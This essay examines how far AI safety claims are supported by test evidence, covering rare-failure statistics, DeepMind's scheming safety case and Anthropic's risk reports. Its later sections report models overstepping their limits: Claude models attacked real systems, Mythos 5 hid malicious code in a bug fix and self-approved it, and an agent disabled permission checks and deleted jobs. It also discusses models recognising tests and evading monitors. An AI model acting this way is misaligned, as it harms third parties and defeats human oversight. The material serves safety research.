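Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies to language models. For families of m prompts each, with a correlation of ρ between results in the same family, the design effect is

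1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of prompts by this figure gives roughly the equivalent number of independent prompts. Suppose the 3,000 prompts come in 100 families of 30, with a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the prompts are equivalent to about 190 independent ones. The supported limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 65.

| Correlation within a family | Equivalent independent prompts | Failure rate supported by a clean result |
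|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 | about 770 | about 1 in 260 |
| 0.5 | about 190 | about 1 in 65 |
| 1 | 100 | about 1 in 33 |

In the last row, each family counts as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains. A developer cannot tell from a clean result which row applies, because without failures there is no variation from which to estimate the correlation. The developer has to estimate it from tests that did produce failures, perhaps on an earlier model.

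Rewordings are still worth testing. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful questions, without trying to make them more effective. Some rewordings changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobia, the chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. Finding no harmful answers to one wording is therefore weak evidence about another wording, and even weaker evidence about the whole topic.

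Conventional software has a similar problem, because inputs that trigger a fault tend to arrive together. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that makes a series of mistakes after a sudden change in driving conditions. The paper shows that an assessor who seriously doubts that the tests are independent can end up less confident after a long run of tests without a failure. The run may mean that the system is reliable, or that each test tends to repeat the previous result.

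### When the required failure rate is very low

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this limit runs for about ten billion hours, on average, before it fails, so engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years, and a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

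Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and that engineers can test quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days instead of a million years. A chatbot is easier to test than a flight computer in one respect, because a developer can run many conversations in parallel, but a person or program still has to judge every answer. Littlewood and Strigini looked back at the debate in 2011 in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubts were now whether engineers could trust the test set-up and the method of deciding which outputs were correct.

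Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no initial opinion about a system's failure rate should believe after it runs without a failure. After t failure-free hours, this observer should give the system a t/(t + s) chance of running for another s hours without a failure, so the chance of another t hours is only one half. Counting requests instead of hours, the observer should give a model with 3,000 clean tests about a 0.3% chance of getting through its next million requests without a failure. That figure reflects how little the observer knows, and someone with good independent reasons to trust the model would put the chance higher.

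A developer's record with earlier products is one such reason, but a weak one. If n products in a row have met the safety requirement, an observer with no other information should give the next one a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting it. After ten successes that is about 92%, and the estimate applies only if the new product resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini expected failure-free tests and a good record together to help, though not enough to support the strictest requirements. Other engineers later quoted them as setting a fixed numerical limit on what anyone could show. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini rejected that reading, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

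### What prior evidence can add

Later work has calculated how much other evidence can reduce the testing needed. In the United States in 2013, human drivers had about 1.09 fatalities for every 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe, the 3/n rule requires 275 million miles without a fatality. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines how that number changes if engineers already have some confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. That confidence might come from verifying a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop.

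With 90% prior confidence, the requirement falls to 69 million miles. With only 10%, it rises to 476 million, because the method takes the least favourable beliefs that are consistent with the engineers' stated confidence. For 90% confidence, it supposes a 90% chance that the car only just meets the goal and a 10% chance that it is slightly worse than a human driver. The clean miles then have to reduce a 10% doubt to 5%. If the prior confidence is θ, the goal is a failure rate of g and the claim is a failure rate below p, the number of clean miles needed for 95% confidence is about

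n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − g).

The same formula works for AI tests. Suppose a developer wants to claim a failure rate below 1 in a million, and has 90% prior confidence that the true rate is 100 times lower. The developer then needs about 750,000 tests without a failure instead of three million, so 3,000 is still far too few.

At 95% prior confidence the formula gives zero, so the developer would not need to run any tests. The claim would then depend entirely on the prior evidence, and a reviewer would have to examine that evidence as closely as any test result.

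Zhao and colleagues also show that, without further prior evidence, no amount of testing without failures supports a claim stricter than the engineers' goal. If the engineers have grounds to believe only that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, more miles without failures will not show that it is 1,000 times safer.

### Mechanisms that cover untested cases

The strongest prior evidence is often a mechanism that makes a failure impossible or very unlikely, whatever the prompt. Suppose a shop's AI assistant can issue refunds, but the payment system rejects any refund above £50. To support the claim that the assistant will never issue an individual refund above £50, the shop needs to check the rule in the payment system, make sure the assistant has no other way to move money, and try hard to get round the limit, but it does not need to run a million test conversations.

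Such a claim covers only what the mechanism enforces. The £50 limit does not stop the assistant from giving the same customer a hundred refunds of £50. Littlewood and Strigini made a related point about mathematical proofs of software. A proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and the real system and surroundings may differ from that description.

Without a mechanism, a developer may be able to use a trend to infer results for untested cases. Engineers routinely do this with physical structures. If a bridge holds 40 tonnes, they can expect it to hold 20, because the strain on it changes smoothly with the load. Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers can't assume the same of software, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs, not under too much of some measurable stress. A model that withstands elaborate attacks may still fail on an ordinary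 rewording. Developers therefore have to show by experiment that a trend exists and how far it continues.

### Forecasting rare failures from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, found a trend of this kind in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that it refuses in one test may produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. They call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. It lets them rank prompts by risk even when every test so far has ended in a refusal.

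Their method has four steps.

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each prompt in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with the risk.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the fraction of prompts that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to a larger n to estimate the riskiest prompt among that many.

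A simplified example with two points shows how the extrapolation works. Suppose that among 1,000 prompts, the tenth riskiest has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest has 10⁻⁴. These represent the worst prompt in 100 and the worst in 1,000, so a tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides the exponent by 1.5, from −6 to −4. If the line stays straight, the next two tenfold increases bring it to −2.67 and then −1.78. The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts is therefore about 1 in 60, although the riskiest prompt tested had a probability of only 1 in 10,000.

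The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Many distributions have upper tails of similar shape, so the highest scores can show how the tail continues. The theory makes a straight line plausible for elicitation probabilities but doesn't guarantee it.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk from the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the other forecasts must have been off by factors of thousands. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind, because they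 make a model look safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. But a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words, so Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of any answer that an automated judge rates as harmful. They altered the model's internal activity so that it produced harmful answers more often, collected a sample, and corrected for the alteration. If the altered model was 1,000 times more likely than the original to produce a given answer, that answer counted as one thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 samples from the original model with no harmful answers would support only an upper limit of 0.6%.

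Their results also show how much testing each question only once can miss. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when asked each one once. When asked each one 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of their reworded questions to forecast the worst risk among the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. Both groups came from the same 309 questions, so the experiment did not test whether the forecasts would hold for new subjects. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside reviewers often lack.

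Other researchers are working on the same estimates. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts physicists' methods for studying rare events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) focuses on the probability of individual rare events. More precise estimates of these probabilities could improve forecasts for a whole deployment.

All such forecasts depend on how far the trend continues. Jones and colleagues tested theirs over at most three orders of magnitude, with test prompts and later prompts from the same source. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion requests means extending the trend over six orders of magnitude, while users change what they ask and attackers learn from their failures. The team expects the method to work at larger scales and suggests repeating the forecast during deployment as new prompts come in. A developer that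 did so could check whether the trend still held before extending it further.

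## Claims that reach beyond the tested domain

The 3/n rule limits what a developer may claim about more prompts of the kind it tested, but many safety claims go beyond such prompts. For example, a developer might test a model on exam questions and then announce that the model cannot help anyone build a weapon, which is a different task. A tested domain consists of a set of tasks and the ability the tester uses them to measure, and a claim can extend beyond that domain at three steps.

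Suppose a model does badly on 200 multiple-choice questions about virology, and its developer concludes that the model could not help a terrorist make a biological or chemical weapon.

1. From the score to the proxy task. The questions are a proxy task, a stand-in for the ability of interest. The low score shows that the model is bad at such questions only if the marking is correct and the testers got the model to do its best.
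2. From the proxy task to the ability. Being bad at the questions shows that the model could not help in a laboratory only if such help depends on the knowledge that the questions test.
3. From one field to another. Weakness in virology is evidence of weakness in chemistry only if there is some reason to expect the two to go together.

Another thousand virology questions would strengthen the first step and do nothing for the other two.

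### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

Psychologists have long worried about the second step, because they can't measure intelligence or extraversion directly, as they can height. They call such a quantity a construct, and a test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to benchmarks for language models. One of their examples is GSM8K, which is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The model answers word problems from school mathematics and scores a point when its answer exactly matches the correct one. The scores support a claim about reasoning only if the problems require that kind of reasoning and exact matching is a good way to detect it.

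Twenty-nine reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. About 78% of the papers defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as any definition of "harmlessness" is. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their questions from easily available datasets, and another 27% took some. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

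Taking questions from a convenient source can distort a result without anyone noticing. Exams that ban calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on one doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers, which language models handle less well. A strict answer format can instead understate a model's ability, because a model that knows the answer may lose the point by formatting it wrongly. About a fifth of the benchmarks required such formats.

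These percentages are approximate because two reviewers assessing the same paper agreed only moderately well. The review covered benchmarks from academic conferences, and developers' private tests for dangerous abilities may be better or worse.

Test-makers can check construct validity by comparing results across tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of benchmarks for mathematical reasoning. If these benchmarks measure the same ability, models that do well on one should do well on the others (convergent validity). Scores on them should also correlate less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). If scores on a mathematics benchmark correlate as strongly with reading scores as with scores on other mathematics benchmarks, the benchmark may mostly measure how well models read the questions.

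Tests of how a model tends to behave have the same problem as tests of what it can do. Many of them describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) invent an example about a model that works inside an AI company. The questionnaire version briefly explains that the company will replace the model tomorrow and that the model could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. An agent, a model that can act through software tools, would instead see lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about an upgrade. It would have to work out what the upgrade meant, and nobody would ask it whether it would copy itself. They consider it an open empirical question whether the questionnaire answer predicts what the agent would do.

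### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe an argument with two premises:

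1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of its own situation and the ability to use it.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows without DeepMind having to prove that the model has good goals. The first premise is part of the threat model, and the reviewers disputed it with examples of severe harm that involved no stealth. The second premise depends on tests.

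DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on five stealth tasks, such as concealing an action, getting past an automated monitor and influencing a person's decision, and on eleven situational awareness tasks. The model did poorly on both sets. DeepMind compared its stealth results with those of human volunteers, but acknowledged that the human results were few and noisy. DeepMind applied its case to the model's immediate successors for only four months, so neither the results nor the case shows what models can do in late 2026.

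To support a claim that a student can't do algebra, a teacher should set problems that anyone who knows algebra would solve. A very hard test doesn't support that claim, because competent students fail it too. Problems that only someone who knows algebra could solve are useful for showing that a student can do it. DeepMind raised the possibility that its tests were too hard or too specific, in which case a model could fail them and still have the ability.

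### How the outside reviewers graded the tests

The review team's six members each spent about a day a week on the case for three months and had little contact with DeepMind. For each claim, they asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They graded the answers in words because the tests overlapped and numbers would have been highly subjective.

| Claim | Support from the tests |
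|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tasks | Moderate |
| The model lacks the stealth of the most skilled humans | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model fails the awareness tasks | Moderate |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

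The evidence gave moderate support to the claims about how the model did on the tasks, but only weak support to those about what it would be unable to do in real use.

Barrett and colleagues found the best evidence about stealth in the tasks on concealment and on avoiding a monitor, where a stealthy model should have done much better. They learned less from a long task that required strategic rule-breaking, because a model that plans badly would fail it whether or not it was stealthy. The task on influencing decisions had a similar weakness, since the outcome could depend on how persuasive the model was or how rushed the person was.

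The eleven awareness tasks provided much less evidence than eleven independent tests would. In nine of them, the model had to notice that a setting in its software environment was blocking its work, and the reviewers declined to count these nine as independent evidence. If results on the nine tasks had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect (the factor by which correlation shrinks the effective sample size) would be 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 5. The nine would then be equivalent to about two independent tasks, for a total of about four with the other two.

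The tasks also covered only part of situational awareness, which DeepMind says includes knowing facts about language models and their deployment, using those facts to get something done, and seeking out new information. The tasks mainly tested whether the model would find and remove an obstacle. A model that understood its situation well could still fail them by giving up early or using the tools clumsily.

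The third step also had a gap. DeepMind worried about sabotage of code and research, but most of the stealth tasks took place in quite different settings, and it conceded that the results might not carry over. The headline claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", was broader still. It did not mention scheming, and it was firmer than the paper's abstract, which called the model "almost certainly incapable". Barrett and colleagues understood the broad wording to be deliberate, on the assumption that human oversight would prevent severe harm whatever the cause. They recommended that DeepMind either name the mechanism and setting in the claim or add arguments for everything else the wording covers.

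The reviewers' reasons deserve more weight than their grades. The two team members who did the grading found the exercise valuable but its results "not directly useful". The team had set out to show that the system was unsafe, and it judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, though it could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case for one or meant it only as research. The team praised DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise, and considered the gaps typical of the field.

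### Anthropic's survey about automated research

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) considered the danger that AI could automate scientific research. Very fast progress in weapons or AI itself could upset the balance of power between countries, or give a model with dangerous goals the means to pursue them. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe "very low" because its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was not close to automating research in "key domains" such as robotics, energy, cyberwarfare and AI.

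Anthropic had expected to support such claims with tests, but the model scored too high on them. It reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set. On another set it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 limit Anthropic had chosen for ruling out the ability of an entry-level researcher. A model that passes such a test doesn't necessarily have the ability, since the test may be too easy, but the developer can no longer use the test as evidence that the model lacks it.

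The main remaining evidence was a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. They said the model could not manage a vague task on its own for a week and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

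To get from this survey to the rating, Anthropic had to infer from the answers that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, then that it could not automate AI research as a whole, and finally that it could not automate research in robotics, energy or weapons.

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, examined this reasoning in March and April. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that appeared after Anthropic's report, but concluded that the report's own evidence did not establish this.

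METR's objections to the first step concern the survey. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was zero. Even a thousand people answering "below 50%" would not have supported "very low". METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

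Five of the 16 had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never gave a direct answer, so the accurate count was 15 people who put the chance below 50% and one who did not answer. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but noted that contacting only the people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result. Describing the survey as an input for "ruling out or in" a danger level could also bias it, METR said.

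Staff may also misjudge the model. METR's own trials had made it doubt that people can estimate how AI affects their work. In Anthropic's survey, estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

METR objected at the second step that AI could speed up research enormously without automating all of it. If models wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, the danger could arise even though the models had not replaced every researcher.

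### AI research as a proxy for other sciences

At the third step, Anthropic called AI research its "early proxy" for research in other fields. It chose AI research because it understands that field best. The proxy works only if AI becomes able to automate AI research no later than research in the other dangerous fields. In that case, a model that cannot automate AI research cannot automate research in the others either.

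METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it, preferably with evidence from several fields. Developers could compare models with human experts in each field, or ask experts who have tried to automate their own work. One plausible reason to agree with METR is that AI researchers work almost entirely on computers, whereas roboticists must build machines and wait for parts. But models may improve fastest where a computer can check each result within seconds, which describes parts of cyberwarfare at least as well as AI research, where a single experiment can take weeks.

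The plant-cell patent in *Goodman* had a similar weakness. More experiments on plants like tobacco would not have supported its claim to all plant cells, just as a larger survey of AI researchers would not show how close AI is to automating work on energy or weapons. But scientists already knew in 1985 that Goodman's method had trouble with plants like wheat, while nobody has shown that Anthropic's proxy fails. Anthropic's claim may well have been true, even though it lacked support at this step.

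Patent law also suggests how to fix the problem. A well-supported reason why AI research must come first would serve as the "general quality" in *Amgen*, and evidence from that one field could then support the rest of the claim.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's second risk report, published in August, rated the danger from automated research as "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog. That is a weaker claim than February's "very low". The company was also less confident in the new rating because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

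The new report included measurements that bear more directly on METR's objection about partial automation. Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, Benzinga (2026) reported. On a test of how well models could replace its researchers, an internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, according to another commentary, thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Both measurements describe AI research at one company, so neither supports extending the claim to other sciences.

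When Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5.1, it again assessed the risk as low, this time referring specifically to "automated AI research and development". Its reasons were that the model remained well below the company's human researchers and was speeding up their work no faster than past trends would suggest. METR's outside testing was consistent with this. A claim worded this way does not depend on AI research being a proxy for anything else.

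### Rewriting the February claim

The February claim was, in short, that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in key domains was very low. To fit the survey, it has to lose the other sciences, refer to the job that the staff were asked about, and drop "very low", which no answer on the form could support. It might then read:

*Claude Opus 4.6 probably could not replace an entry-level AI researcher at Anthropic within three months, even with modest improvements to the software around it. Of the 16 staff we asked, 15 took this view, four of them only after we had contacted them about their first answer, and one did not answer directly. We offer no evidence about research in other fields.*

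This version no longer gives any level of catastrophic risk, so it is much less useful to someone deciding whether the model is safe to deploy. To justify the original wording, Anthropic would need better evidence about AI research and some evidence about the other fields. It could start with the two or three fields that AI seems most likely to automate early, and have specialists in those fields test the model on their own work. If Opus 4.6 had fallen further short in cyberwarfare and weapons research than in AI research, Anthropic would have had a reason to treat AI research as an early proxy for the other fields.

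## Claims that reach beyond the tested deployment or model version

A developer can measure the right ability in the right field and still overclaim, because the system it tested may differ from the one people use. The same model can do more with better software around it, and it can cause more harm without its filters or with different users. A safety claim therefore has to specify the deployment as well as the model.

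### What a deployment consists of

A deployment is a model together with everything that determines what it can do and who can make it do those things. Suppose a developer tests a coding assistant under the conditions in the middle column of the table below, then announces that the assistant is "safe for software teams" without mentioning those conditions. The claim then also covers the conditions in the right-hand column.

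| Element | What the developer tested | What the announcement also covers |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version on sale in March | Every later update sold under the same name |
| Tools and memory | A chat window | An agent with a web browser and notes from earlier sessions |
| Safeguards | The model with its filters running | The same model with the filters off |
| Users | The developer's own engineers | Contractors, new recruits and anyone with a stolen password |
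| Permissions | Reading files | Deleting and publishing them |
| Scale | A thousand sessions | A hundred million sessions |
| Oversight | An engineer who approves each action | Nobody looking until something breaks |

A model's name can leave the deployment unclear. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as "two configurations" of one new model. It put Fable 5 on general release and offered Mythos 5 only to invited organisations. According to the security-blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the two share the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), but Fable 5 has broader filters against dangerous requests. A test of Fable 5 with its filters on is therefore poor evidence about Mythos 5.

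The same commentary describes an accident at Anthropic that involved both permissions and oversight. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic had no monitoring record for any of the agents and discovered the deletion only because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent that deleted them was trying to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this.

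When Barrett and colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found that DeepMind had limited it to "internal deployment" without explaining which teams would use the model, for what, or under whose oversight. The phrase might mean a few research groups or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Chrome, Gmail and Search. The reviewers also could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or included its tools, long-term memory and guardrails.

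What counts as "internal" deployment affects how much evidence a safety case needs. Car engineers grade a hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed to it and how easily someone could control it. When Barrett and colleagues applied this approach to Gemini, the exposure grade depended on what "internal" meant. If staff across Google used the model on products with worldwide reach, exposure could be high, and DeepMind would need much stronger evidence than for a small research trial.

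### Eleven months without biological-weapons filters

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a deployment that its February report had left out. Anthropic uses classifiers, AI systems that check conversations and block some of them, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It also pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers, and uses this work in training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on any traffic on the platforms where the contractors did this work from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026.

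About 50,000 people had access to the models, and they produced some 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations. The vendors who employed them also vetted them, and Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers in its threat models.

The cause was a software flag intended only for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and the system from recording what they would have blocked. Anthropic's reviewers therefore received no warnings from the platforms, which is also what would have happened if nobody had asked a dangerous question.

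In its February report, published nine months into the gap, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon "very low". It has since explained that this assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Because the rating was about the models, it covered everyone who could use them, but much of the support for it came from safeguards that 50,000 of those people never encountered.

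Anthropic later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people sent during the gap to flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations that could have served either legitimate research or a weapon, but no clear misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public, partly because most conversations were short, and someone building a weapon would need repeated help over weeks.

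The search provides the least evidence about attackers who would be hardest to spot. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that an attacker could probably have been hired by one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. That person's dangerous questions would have looked like everyone else's. Staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. By the 3/n rule, 30 clean results mean that up to about 10% of the rest, or more than 30 transcripts, could still be a problem. The search's reliability also depends on how often Sonnet 5 misses harmful content.

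Anthropic changed its rating for February from "very low" to "low" even though it had found no misuse. The change was reasonable because the rating concerned how likely a catastrophe was at the time, and an exploitable weakness raises that likelihood even if nobody uses it. Anthropic also concluded that the discovery implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Contractors also gained access to models outside their assignments. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biological classifiers to block requests. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

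### Narrowing the claim without changing the deployment

Anthropic could have corrected the February overclaim with a few extra words:

*Where our biological classifiers are running, the risk that someone uses our models to make a known biological weapon is very low.*

This version leaves out the contractor platforms, and the classifier evidence supports it far better than it supported the original. But if Anthropic had published it in February and done nothing else, the same 50,000 people would have kept using the unfiltered models until April. As with the medical chatbot that children could use, the deployment would have been broader than the claim.

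The extra words could still have helped if they had led someone to ask where the classifiers were *not* running. To answer that, Anthropic would have had to list every route a person or program could use to reach a model, then send a few forbidden requests through each. The flag disabled the classifiers for all traffic on the contractor platforms, so even one such request there would probably have exposed the gap, which millions of tests on the customer service would have missed.

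A change to the deployment reduced the danger. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes other changes made since then. The company has extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of agents, and it is building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

Makers of self-driving cars set written limits on their use and build in ways to enforce them. SAE International's standard J3016 uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or times of day. A driverless taxi might operate only in a mapped part of one city, and it should stop safely if thick fog comes down. AI developers can enforce some limits in the same way. For example, a server can refuse to run a model unless the classifiers are working, and can restrict which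 tools each account may use. But software can detect fog or a city boundary much more easily than a user's age or intentions.

### When a model recognises the test

A developer can copy every element of a deployment into its tests and still see different behaviour, because the model may be able to tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Drivers slow down when they see a speed camera, so measurements taken there understate how fast they drive elsewhere. Test results are misleading in the same way if a model behaves better when it recognises a test.

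A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a model recognises a fraction a of tests and always behaves well in those. When it thinks the situation is real, it misbehaves at a rate h. The developer then sees misbehaviour in only

(1 − a)h

of its tests. After 3,000 tests with no misbehaviour, the 3/n rule limits this figure to 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises half of all tests, its true rate of misbehaviour in real use could be as high as 1 in 500. If it recognises 90%, the limit is 1 in 100, and at 99% it is 1 in 10. The developer may not know which figure applies, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

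In its August 2026 report, Anthropic listed among the limitations of its case that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". But it argued that this awareness only partly undermines its alignment tests, which check whether a model's behaviour and goals match what its developer intended. The commentator thezvi objects that awareness undermines the tests much more if the model is dangerous.

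The objection is serious because a harmless model has no reason to behave differently in a test. Suppose that harmless models always pass a certain test, and that dangerous models pass it only 10% of the time when they don't recognise it. If they never recognise it, a harmless model is ten times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. But if dangerous models recognise the test 90% of the time and always pass when they do, they pass 91% of the time overall. A harmless model is then only about 1.1 times as likely to pass, so a pass provides almost no evidence that a model is harmless. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer cannot assume that correcting for evaluation awareness requires the same small adjustment for every model.

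Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an error in the set-up had connected them to the open internet. As is usual in such exercises, they ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its released models.

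To test whether the models would have stopped if it had been clear that the targets were real, Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the exercise was not a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was now more likely, but still carried out attacks. A mistaken belief about the setting therefore does not fully explain its behavior, although the edited transcript was itself a test and the model may have recognized it as one. Anthropic also found that the models kept to their assigned exercises and sometimes tried to stop.

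In a second case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in July 2026 with internet access deliberately turned on. The model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, according to the security-blog commentary, the model hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix, submitted it to a software project, and used a second account to approve the change.

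Nine in 43 is about 21%, but that figure applies only to Mythos 5 with its safeguards off, on one exercise, with internet access. Saying that Fable 5 attacks strangers in a fifth of its tasks would be an overclaim, and so would citing good behaviour in a filtered chat window as evidence that Mythos 5 is safe with internet access and no filters. Anthropic cited the incidents but only raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", although it thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low".

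### What monitoring and searches cover

Developers can avoid part of the problem by monitoring models in real use, where there is no test for the model to recognise, but how much they learn depends on how much of that use they monitor. At the time of the August report, Anthropic's monitors checked 25% of the higher-impact actions taken by its common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools. If the monitors sample at random and flag every bad action they check, about 11 bad actions would have to occur among the higher-impact coding actions for the monitors to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. In the other traffic, it would take about 1,500.

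A model may also be able to tell when it is being monitored, much as it may recognise an evaluation. When Anthropic (2025) tested whether Claude Opus 4 could get round occasional spot-checks, the model did extremely poorly, though somewhat better when monitored and unmonitored situations were obviously different. If a developer leaves a recognisable kind of traffic unmonitored, a model can spot that difference more easily.

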